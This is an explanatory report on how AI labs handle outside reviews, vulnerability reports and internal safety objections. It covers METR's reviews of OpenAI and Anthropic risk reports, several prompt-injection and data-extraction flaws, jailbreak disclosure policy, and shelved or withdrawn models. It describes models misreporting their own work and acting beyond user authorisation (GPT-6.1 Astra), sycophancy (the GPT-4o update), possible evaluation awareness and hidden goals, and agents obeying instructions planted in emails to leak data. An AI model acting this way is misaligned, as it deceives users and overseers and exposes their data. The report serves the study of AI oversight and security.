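The influence of the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is much better documented, because OpenAI listed the recommendations it received and what it did with them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It can't recall such a model or add safeguards to it later, so it needed to know before release what an attacker could retrain the model to do.

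To test what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's staff rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, trained it further on biology and hacking, and checked whether it reached "High" capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes the method and reports that the retrained models performed below o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below High.

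METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, non-public details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, and held a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers labelled highly urgent.

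Several of the adopted recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. METR (2025) explained that the older o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so the conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High depended heavily on that test. The conclusion might have been wrong if the test was faulty or if OpenAI had not trained the model hard enough for it.

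METR asked OpenAI to check the ProtocolQA test and to train the model on material that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data consisting of biological procedures with deliberate errors, and wrote a new test based on procedures unavailable online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. No model reached the experts' score on the new test either.

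OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three of the urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it is an imperfect guide to the problems of a real laboratory. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal it could not get elsewhere and that removing it would leave a major gap. Another was to let the model make several attempts at every evaluation and keep the best result. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing so for the rest. Both answers seem reasonable.

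METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reported that OpenAI had adopted nine of these, although its summary table adds up to eight. METR counted one recommendation as only partially addressed, which may explain the difference. That recommendation asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI answered that it decides this through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it would not share them or the reasoning behind them, so METR could check how OpenAI measured the model but not what result would have stopped the release.

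OpenAI had also limited the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that improved its tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities, and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The adoption rate of one half is weak evidence of how open OpenAI was to advice, because the company had ruled out the most demanding recommendations beforehand.

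Still, OpenAI and METR agree that outsiders privately identified weaknesses and that OpenAI corrected several of them before release. These corrections changed the evidence for the release. OpenAI released the model after its internal reviewers concluded that it was below High. The company also argued that the release would add little danger because other companies' open models already scored at or near the same level in biology, and the outside reviewers' recommendations had no bearing on that argument. The case therefore falls short of a private success in the strict sense, since nobody has shown that the review led OpenAI to change, delay or withhold the model.

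### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic asked METR to review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was mainly about Claude Opus 4. The report argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

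METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began on 20 August 2025 and lasted about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and samples of its test data. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so METR could influence only what Anthropic claimed about the model and how it trained later ones.

METR's most valuable contribution was to ask Anthropic to confirm, as one of a list of assumptions, that it had not penalised models during training for suspicious reasoning. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relies on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway.

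Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and proposed steps to reduce the pressure in future training.

This is better evidence of an evaluator's influence than the Apollo case. Anthropic had given a wrong, or at least overconfident, answer and corrected it because METR kept asking. This account comes from METR, but Anthropic read METR's review before publication and made no changes to it. Anthropic made the correction in a document, and it may also have affected how the company trains its models. To confirm that, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic changed in training and whether it had already planned those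 changes.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had probably dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

METR still had three significant concerns about how much Anthropic's tests could reveal. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised the alignment tests as tests (evaluation awareness). Finally, it said Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

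That reassurance weakens as models improve, and METR's disagreements with Anthropic grew in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, again objected that evaluation awareness could undermine the alignment tests. It added that people had since seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more to find. METR also thought Anthropic had given too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, relying mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

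Anthropic sent METR a new version on 3 March, and METR wrote a second review under the same title. In February METR had objected to Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR pointed out that bad goals might also come from other stages of training. By March METR had dropped this objection and changed its verdict on the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". Anthropic presumably rewrote the argument. But METR remained "uncertain" about a more important claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment.

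Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. It had said in its report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In one answer, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true result was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

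METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March. It said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, so readers still had the older text when METR's criticisms came out. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to use that evidence, but a lab deciding whether to release a model would not have it yet.

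METR was harshest about a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its review, published on 8 May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on another small staff survey, with coarse answer options and questions that METR thought badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

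METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) considered changes that Anthropic was expected to make and still found the conclusion poorly supported. Neither version applied to Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's argument covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

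In all three exercises, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has shown that it will correct a document and publish an unflattering review, which is more than many companies do. Nobody has yet seen how it would respond if METR concluded that a model already on sale was too dangerous.

### A GPT-4 tester who went to the board

An older case shows how such advice can go badly. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, months before its release in March 2023. He told his story publicly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By his account, the early model would help with almost any request, however harmful, and he came to believe OpenAI was not doing enough to control it. He discussed what he had seen with a few trusted people outside the company, then took his concern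 to an OpenAI board member. OpenAI dropped him from the testing programme.

This is Labenz's own account of a private dispute, and it does not establish why OpenAI removed him. The company may have resented his going over its managers' heads, but it may also have objected, as most companies would, to a tester discussing a secret product with outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's work with outside assessors back to the launch of GPT-4 but does not mention Labenz. OpenAI did more safety work on GPT-4 before releasing it, and nothing shows that his warning affected that work.

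The episode is also four years old, and OpenAI has since developed formal procedures for outside testing. It is useful mainly as a contrast with Apollo and METR, which answered questions a lab had asked and reported to the people who had asked them. Labenz objected more broadly that OpenAI's whole approach was inadequate, and he took his objection to someone who could overrule the staff running the test. His experience suggests that a lab may welcome advice about a model and still react badly to a tester who challenges the company's judgment, although a single disputed case can't establish that.

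### Who sets the terms

The labs decided most of what these evaluators could find out. Anthropic chose Apollo and gave it an early snapshot. Testing early made sense because Anthropic could still fix the model, but Apollo's results did not describe the product customers received. Findings from a test of the final version apply to the real product, but by then the lab is least willing to change it. Testing both versions would solve this but take longer.

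Evaluators also have to take much of what a lab tells them on trust. During the pilot review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, so that it could check for misrepresentation, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it needed Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo about the tests on Opus 4.

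Labs usually also have a say in what evaluators publish. METR sent its post on gpt-oss to OpenAI for approval under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for one material edit. It wanted METR to remove a reference to differences between OpenAI's draft paper and the published version, because it regards drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers would need to compare the two versions to see how OpenAI responded to METR's advice.

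The labs have reasons for these arrangements beyond protecting themselves. OpenAI says few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment and expertise to repeat its attack on gpt-oss, so reviewers could contribute more by criticising the method. It says nondisclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold, and that it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Anthropic blacked out details that might help people misuse its models or help its competitors. METR saw the unredacted pilot report and thought these redactions were justified on balance.

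Similarly, METR accepts many of the restrictions because some questions can't be answered from outside. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR left out the general risk of a model sabotaging the lab that built it, saying that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. METR has also won better terms. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies had no right to approve the published report, unlike in some earlier arrangements. METR called this a meaningful improvement but acknowledged that the project was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

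More disclosure by the labs has limited value. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic's August 2026 report for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But Mowshowitz's favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. Its examples are the improved tests for gpt-oss and a panel of experts who judged how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help a novice with biology. In both cases, outsiders added to the evidence that OpenAI considered before a release, but OpenAI gives no example of a release that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because an evaluator advised it to.

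## Vulnerabilities reported privately by security researchers

METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on gpt-oss. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product already on sale are usually freer, because they can study it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Many still follow coordinated disclosure, telling the company first and publishing later. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached after a long struggle.

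### How coordinated disclosure works

The handling of a flaw called ShadowLeak followed the usual steps. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read a user's email and files while it compiles a report. Radware (2025), a security company, found that an attacker could steal private data by sending the user a single email. The user did not have to open it, because the agent would read it and follow the instructions inside. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would not have seen the theft.

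Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which receives such reports on behalf of other companies. Reports are then triaged, meaning that someone checks whether the flaw is real, whether the company accepts reports of that kind, and how urgent it is. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI on 19 June, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack the same day. OpenAI repaired the flaw in early August without telling Radware, according to the timeline reproduced in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*. Radware meanwhile kept the attack secret so that nobody else could use it. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September, and Radware published on 18 September.

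Outsiders can check private vulnerability reports more easily than any other kind of private engagement. The process is meant to end in publication, whereas a government institute and a lab can work together for a year without telling anyone. Whoever reported the flaw and the company both have dated messages, so either can contradict a false account. The flaw is also specific enough to test again, and Radware confirmed to SecurityWeek that its ShadowLeak attack no longer worked. But the published dates usually come from whoever reported the flaw, often a company that sells protection against that kind of flaw. Radware used its ShadowLeak announcement to advertise a webinar.

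### Six cases and their dates

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, which can include private information. The team discovered the flaw in July 2023. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200 and confirmed them by searching nine terabytes of public web text. The model had previously seemed to have memorised almost nothing. The team told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days after finding the flaw, and allowed 90 days for a repair, a standard period in computer security.

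Nasr and colleagues then judged it safe to publish. They do not mention any change by OpenAI in their disclosure statement, so the case does not count as a private success. The embargo was also less secure than it looked, because other researchers had posted about the same odd behaviour in early August, before OpenAI received the report. Those researchers did not realise that the model was reproducing its training data.

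Several of the same people worked on a better documented case. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could work out the last layer of some commercial models, the part that turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. They copied this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that copying it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack revealed a model's width, a rough guide to its size, which companies treat as a trade secret. It could not be directly extended to the rest of the model.

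The attack depended on two features of the programming interface. One gave the model's probabilities for particular words, and the other let developers make chosen words more or less likely. OpenAI and Google restricted the use of these features together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the second feature and was not vulnerable. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates their private notices to December 2023 and OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024.

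Carlini and colleagues state that the two companies made these changes in response to the attack. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and many worked at Google DeepMind, so the statement is close to confirmation by both companies, though it is not an official announcement from either. OpenAI had also approved the tests on its models and confirmed that the results were correct. In return, the researchers deleted the stolen data and did not publish the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

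Of the six cases, the clearest confirmation is for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The start-up Aim Security found that an attacker could make Copilot leak data by sending its user an email. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the data at risk included the user's whole chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, by which time an ordinary 90-day deadline would have expired. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and thanked Aim for reporting it.

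Aurascape, another security company, found a flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Mode, where CAISI had found two flaws that summer. A user could have bypassed some safeguards by tampering with the temporary cloud computer on which the agent runs. The problem was confined to the user's own session and exposed no customer data. OpenAI confirmed the report on the day it arrived and released a patch within two weeks, according to TechIntelPro's *Aurascape Aura Labs Resolves ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability* (2025), a digest of Aurascape's announcement.

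The most recent of the six is ZombieAgent, which Radware reported privately to OpenAI and published in January 2026. It exploited ChatGPT's memory and connections to other services, and could have let an attacker steal data and keep access afterwards. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates OpenAI's patch to December 2025. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so its claim that thefts had already occurred deserves little weight without another source.

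| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | No fix in the disclosure statement | November 2023 | Unknown | About 90 |
| Last layer of OpenAI and Google models | December 2023 | 3 March 2024 (OpenAI); shortly before (Google) | March 2024 | About 90 | More than 90 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 | 131 to 161 |
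| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | About 50 | 92 |
| Workspace flaw, ChatGPT Agent Mode | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 14 or fewer | 22 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | By December 2025 | December 2025 | By 8 January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The ranges for EchoLeak allow for any report date in January and any fix date in May. Information Security Buzz dates Microsoft's fix to May, but Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft took five months, which would put the fix in June.

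Most of the changes were narrow repairs. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Any assistant that reads untrusted messages, can see private data and can send data out is open to such attacks. Gruss thought that a lasting solution would require a fundamental redesign, because current agents handle trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same "thought process". OpenAI's experience supports him. Within months of OpenAI repairing ShadowLeak, Radware had built on that attack to produce ZombieAgent. OpenAI and Google went further in response to Carlini and colleagues by restricting an interface that developers were using, but the attack remained possible at a higher price.

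### Whether companies act only because publication is coming

These cases count as successes of private engagement, but the researcher is going to publish anyway, so the company may be fixing the flaw to avoid embarrassment. If so, the private report only gives the company a head start, and the cases are weak evidence of what companies do when nobody will ever find out.

The case of the stolen model layer fits the objection best. Carlini and colleagues observed a 90-day waiting period, and Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces only after it ended, just before the paper appeared. The companies may also have needed the time because they were removing something developers might have built products around. The dates fit either explanation.

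The other cases fit that explanation less well. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about six weeks before Radware published and didn't tell Radware, which would be odd if it was trying to head off a bad announcement. The flaw Aurascape reported took two weeks at most to fix. The announcements of these two flaws mention no fixed deadline. Aim decided to wait until Microsoft had fully solved the problem, however long that took, and Microsoft still solved it. CAISI, which reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws that OpenAI fixed in one business day, was a government partner with no product to advertise.

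In this small group, the reports with a 90-day deadline did not get faster repairs than most of the others. The flaws differed too much for this to show that deadlines are useless. A company will hurry to fix a flaw that lets strangers read its customers' email, but may care much less about one that lets a researcher measure the width of its model. The slowest repair with a known date was for EchoLeak, where Aim had set no deadline. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and attributed part of the delay to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of problem to them. Customers were exposed throughout, although Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw.

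Even without a deadline, OpenAI and Microsoft could expect publication eventually, because Radware, Aim and Aurascape all sell security products and a well-known discovery helps advertise them. A fair test of the objection would need reports from people who could not or would not publish. Confidentiality agreements cover many of those reports, so outsiders cannot see how quickly companies acted on them. The government testers' findings are the main exception, and they suggest that a lab will fix vulnerabilities without facing a publication date, at least when the report comes from a partner it has invited in.

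A deadline can also fail to get a flaw fixed. On 9 October 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers, reported that Open WebUI was sending login details unencrypted. Open WebUI makes software for running AI models and is not a lab. It closed the report the next day. The Zero Day Initiative asked why, then asked for a fix, and in December warned that it would publish. The warning brought no fix, and it published on 9 January 2026, 92 days after the report. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Open WebUI Cleartext Transmission of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) could only advise users to restrict their use of the product.

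### Reports that labs exclude or ignore

The successful cases in the table mostly involved flaws that a traditional security team would recognise, such as ones that allow data theft or tampering with a computer. Researchers have a harder time when they report that a model will explain how to do something very harmful.

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company excludes problems with the model itself from its bounty programme and directs people to report them to a safety email address, which he used. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He says he received only an automated response. Nothing public suggests that the company fixed the problem, though it may have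 done so without telling him, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak.

Barton-Cooper had little leverage, because publishing the jailbreak could have helped someone build a chemical weapon. A researcher who finds a data-theft flaw can wait 90 days and publish the details once the company has repaired it. A responsible researcher with a jailbreak like this cannot publish until the company has acted, so the company can prevent publication indefinitely by doing nothing. The objection about deadlines looks strongest here, though one unanswered email doesn't establish that publicity would have worked.

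Google DeepMind and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines and that users should report them inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's argument, saying that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google is probably right that the underlying weakness will take years to remove, but that is a poor reason to refuse details of a particular attack, which it might be able to block much sooner.

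Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, one of the outside organisations that tested ChatGPT Agent, and has contacts at several labs. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper report that labs dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. They suspect that some companies prefer not to acknowledge reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. The motive is plausible, but they give no example of a lab ignoring a report for that reason, and a lab with too few staff to handle reports would also leave them unanswered.

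### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a software bug

Software companies have an established process for handling bugs. Someone confirms the bug, gives it a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and rates the damage it could do, so that everyone affected knows what to fix first. EchoLeak received the number CVE-2025-32711 and a rating of critical. The trade association techUK (2025) argued that this process would not work for AI threats in general, because it was built for static lines of code.

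A programmer can usually find the code that causes an ordinary bug and correct it, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there may be no faulty line to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that flaws in machine learning are often harder to pin down than ordinary bugs but can still be easy to exploit. A person who finds the right wording can use a jailbreak without knowing why it works, while the engineers who have to stop it must guess which other wordings would work too.

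People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has revealed anything dangerous. A stranger reading a customer's email is plainly a problem, but a model's explanation of a software weakness could help either an attacker or a defender. To make its safeguards harder to bypass, Anthropic deliberately has Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. A researcher who gets one of those requests through has beaten the safeguard but may have obtained nothing useful to a criminal.

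UK AISI has tried to adapt ordinary security methods to flaws in AI safeguards. It wrote *From bugs to bypasses* with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. According to Professional Security, the advice draws on UK AISI's own safeguard tests and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The two bodies broadly welcomed schemes that invite the public to report ways around safeguards, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes.

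Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their recommendations. A lab should define the scope of its programme clearly, so that participants know what counts as a success. It should address known weaknesses before opening the programme. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique number. These rules are sensible, and under the first, some researchers would have known in advance that a company did not want their reports.

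UK AISI and the NCSC also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left several hard questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used. A jailbreak that matters little in a homework helper could be serious in an agent with access to a company's network.

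They also asked how companies should work together when the same attack succeeds against several models. A software bug usually affects one product, but a universal jailbreak found on one lab's model may also work on its competitors' models, so a fix by one company can leave the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Carlini and colleagues had treated their attack this way in 2023, notifying every vulnerable service they knew of and several others that might be vulnerable to variants. They could do so because they had not promised any company to keep the attack secret.

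### Bug bounties and confidentiality

A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw to the lab instead of selling it. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the lab grades their findings by criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's rules forbid participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its express consent.

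Labs have good reason to keep working instructions for a weapon secret, but permanent silence about whether a flaw existed and how long it took to fix is harder to justify. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the embargo lasts a few months, and the researcher may warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who signs one of these bounty agreements may tell a second lab that the same jailbreak works on its model. Some skilled people may decide not to take part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to the agreement. One wrote that the subject interested them but that signing was a lot to ask.

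These agreements also hide any successes. A bounty may have led to dozens of repairs that meet every other condition for a private success, but if the researcher must stay silent, only the lab can disclose them.

After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic started a more open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure on Anthropic to show the government that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits their explanation, although biological findings may also be more dangerous to discuss in public.

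The two writers want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected lab at once and arrange publication after a limited embargo. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and will only help if labs respond to the reports.

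### Anthropic's proposal for scoring jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a common way to decide which cyber jailbreaks matter most. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic was drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scheme has four criteria. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth measures how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

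A draft that Anthropic published a few days later adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0.

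*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, while an attack copied from common tutorials would be CJS-0. Anthropic also considered a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

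The Fable 5 bypass found by Amazon researchers can illustrate how the scale works. It made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0, regardless of the other three criteria. But Anthropic supplied both the facts and the scale, and it had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate this finding as harmless. A different assessor might have asked whether Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities faster or more reliably than the weaker models did, and given it a point or two.

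The discoverability criterion gives a score of zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the maximum score to one that is already public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because criminals cannot use a method they don't know about. But a researcher who tells only the lab can receive a lower severity rating than one who posts the same jailbreak online. If labs use the rating to decide what to fix first, as Anthropic proposes, the researcher who reports privately may wait longer for a fix. Reviewers could raise the rating to correct for this, but the lab that receives the report would normally decide whether to do so.

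## Internal objections and test results that delayed or stopped a release

An employee who finds a fault in an unreleased model depends on managers to act, and has much less freedom to publish than an outside researcher, who can usually do so if the lab doesn't answer. When a lab holds a model back, news reports tend to say it did so "over safety concerns", a phrase that can describe three different events. An employee may have objected and persuaded managers who were free to go ahead. The model may have failed an internal test, triggering a rule the company had already adopted that blocked the release. Or the leaders may have decided to wait for reasons of their own.

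An internal objection counts as private engagement if managers act on it. A failed test counts only if someone used the result to argue for a delay, because if a rule blocks the release automatically, nobody has to be persuaded. A leader's decision to wait may not have been prompted by a private concern.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that had passed its tests but that the company's testers had doubts about. The update turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

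The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of customers who tried it had liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly bothered by its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update on 25 April. Users complained loudly over the weekend, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later said the release was the wrong decision.

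OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them, and they probably also prefer such a model in a trial, so OpenAI's trial had a similar weakness. The testers were looking for something other than approval, so OpenAI should have given their unease more weight.

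OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the trial results were good. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add evaluations for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

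Private objection clearly failed here, while public complaint succeeded within three days. But the objection was weak. A tester who says that a model feels wrong gives managers little to weigh against good results. A transcript of the model encouraging a dangerous plan might have been more persuasive. Outsiders also don't know how hard the testers pressed their point.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Nearly seventeen months after that promise, OpenAI withheld a model partly because of how the model reported its own work. GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the company's flagship, was designed to do more complex tasks without human help. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t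 Quite Meet the Bar'*).

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises the two faults the Journal described. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misrepresented what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and at times trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

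Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the substance on the record. Her statement in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* said that the model was less lazy than before but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. That is milder than "deception", because a model that leaves a failed step out of its report may be hiding the failure or may just be summarising badly, and Jain's statement is consistent with either. Jain also told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

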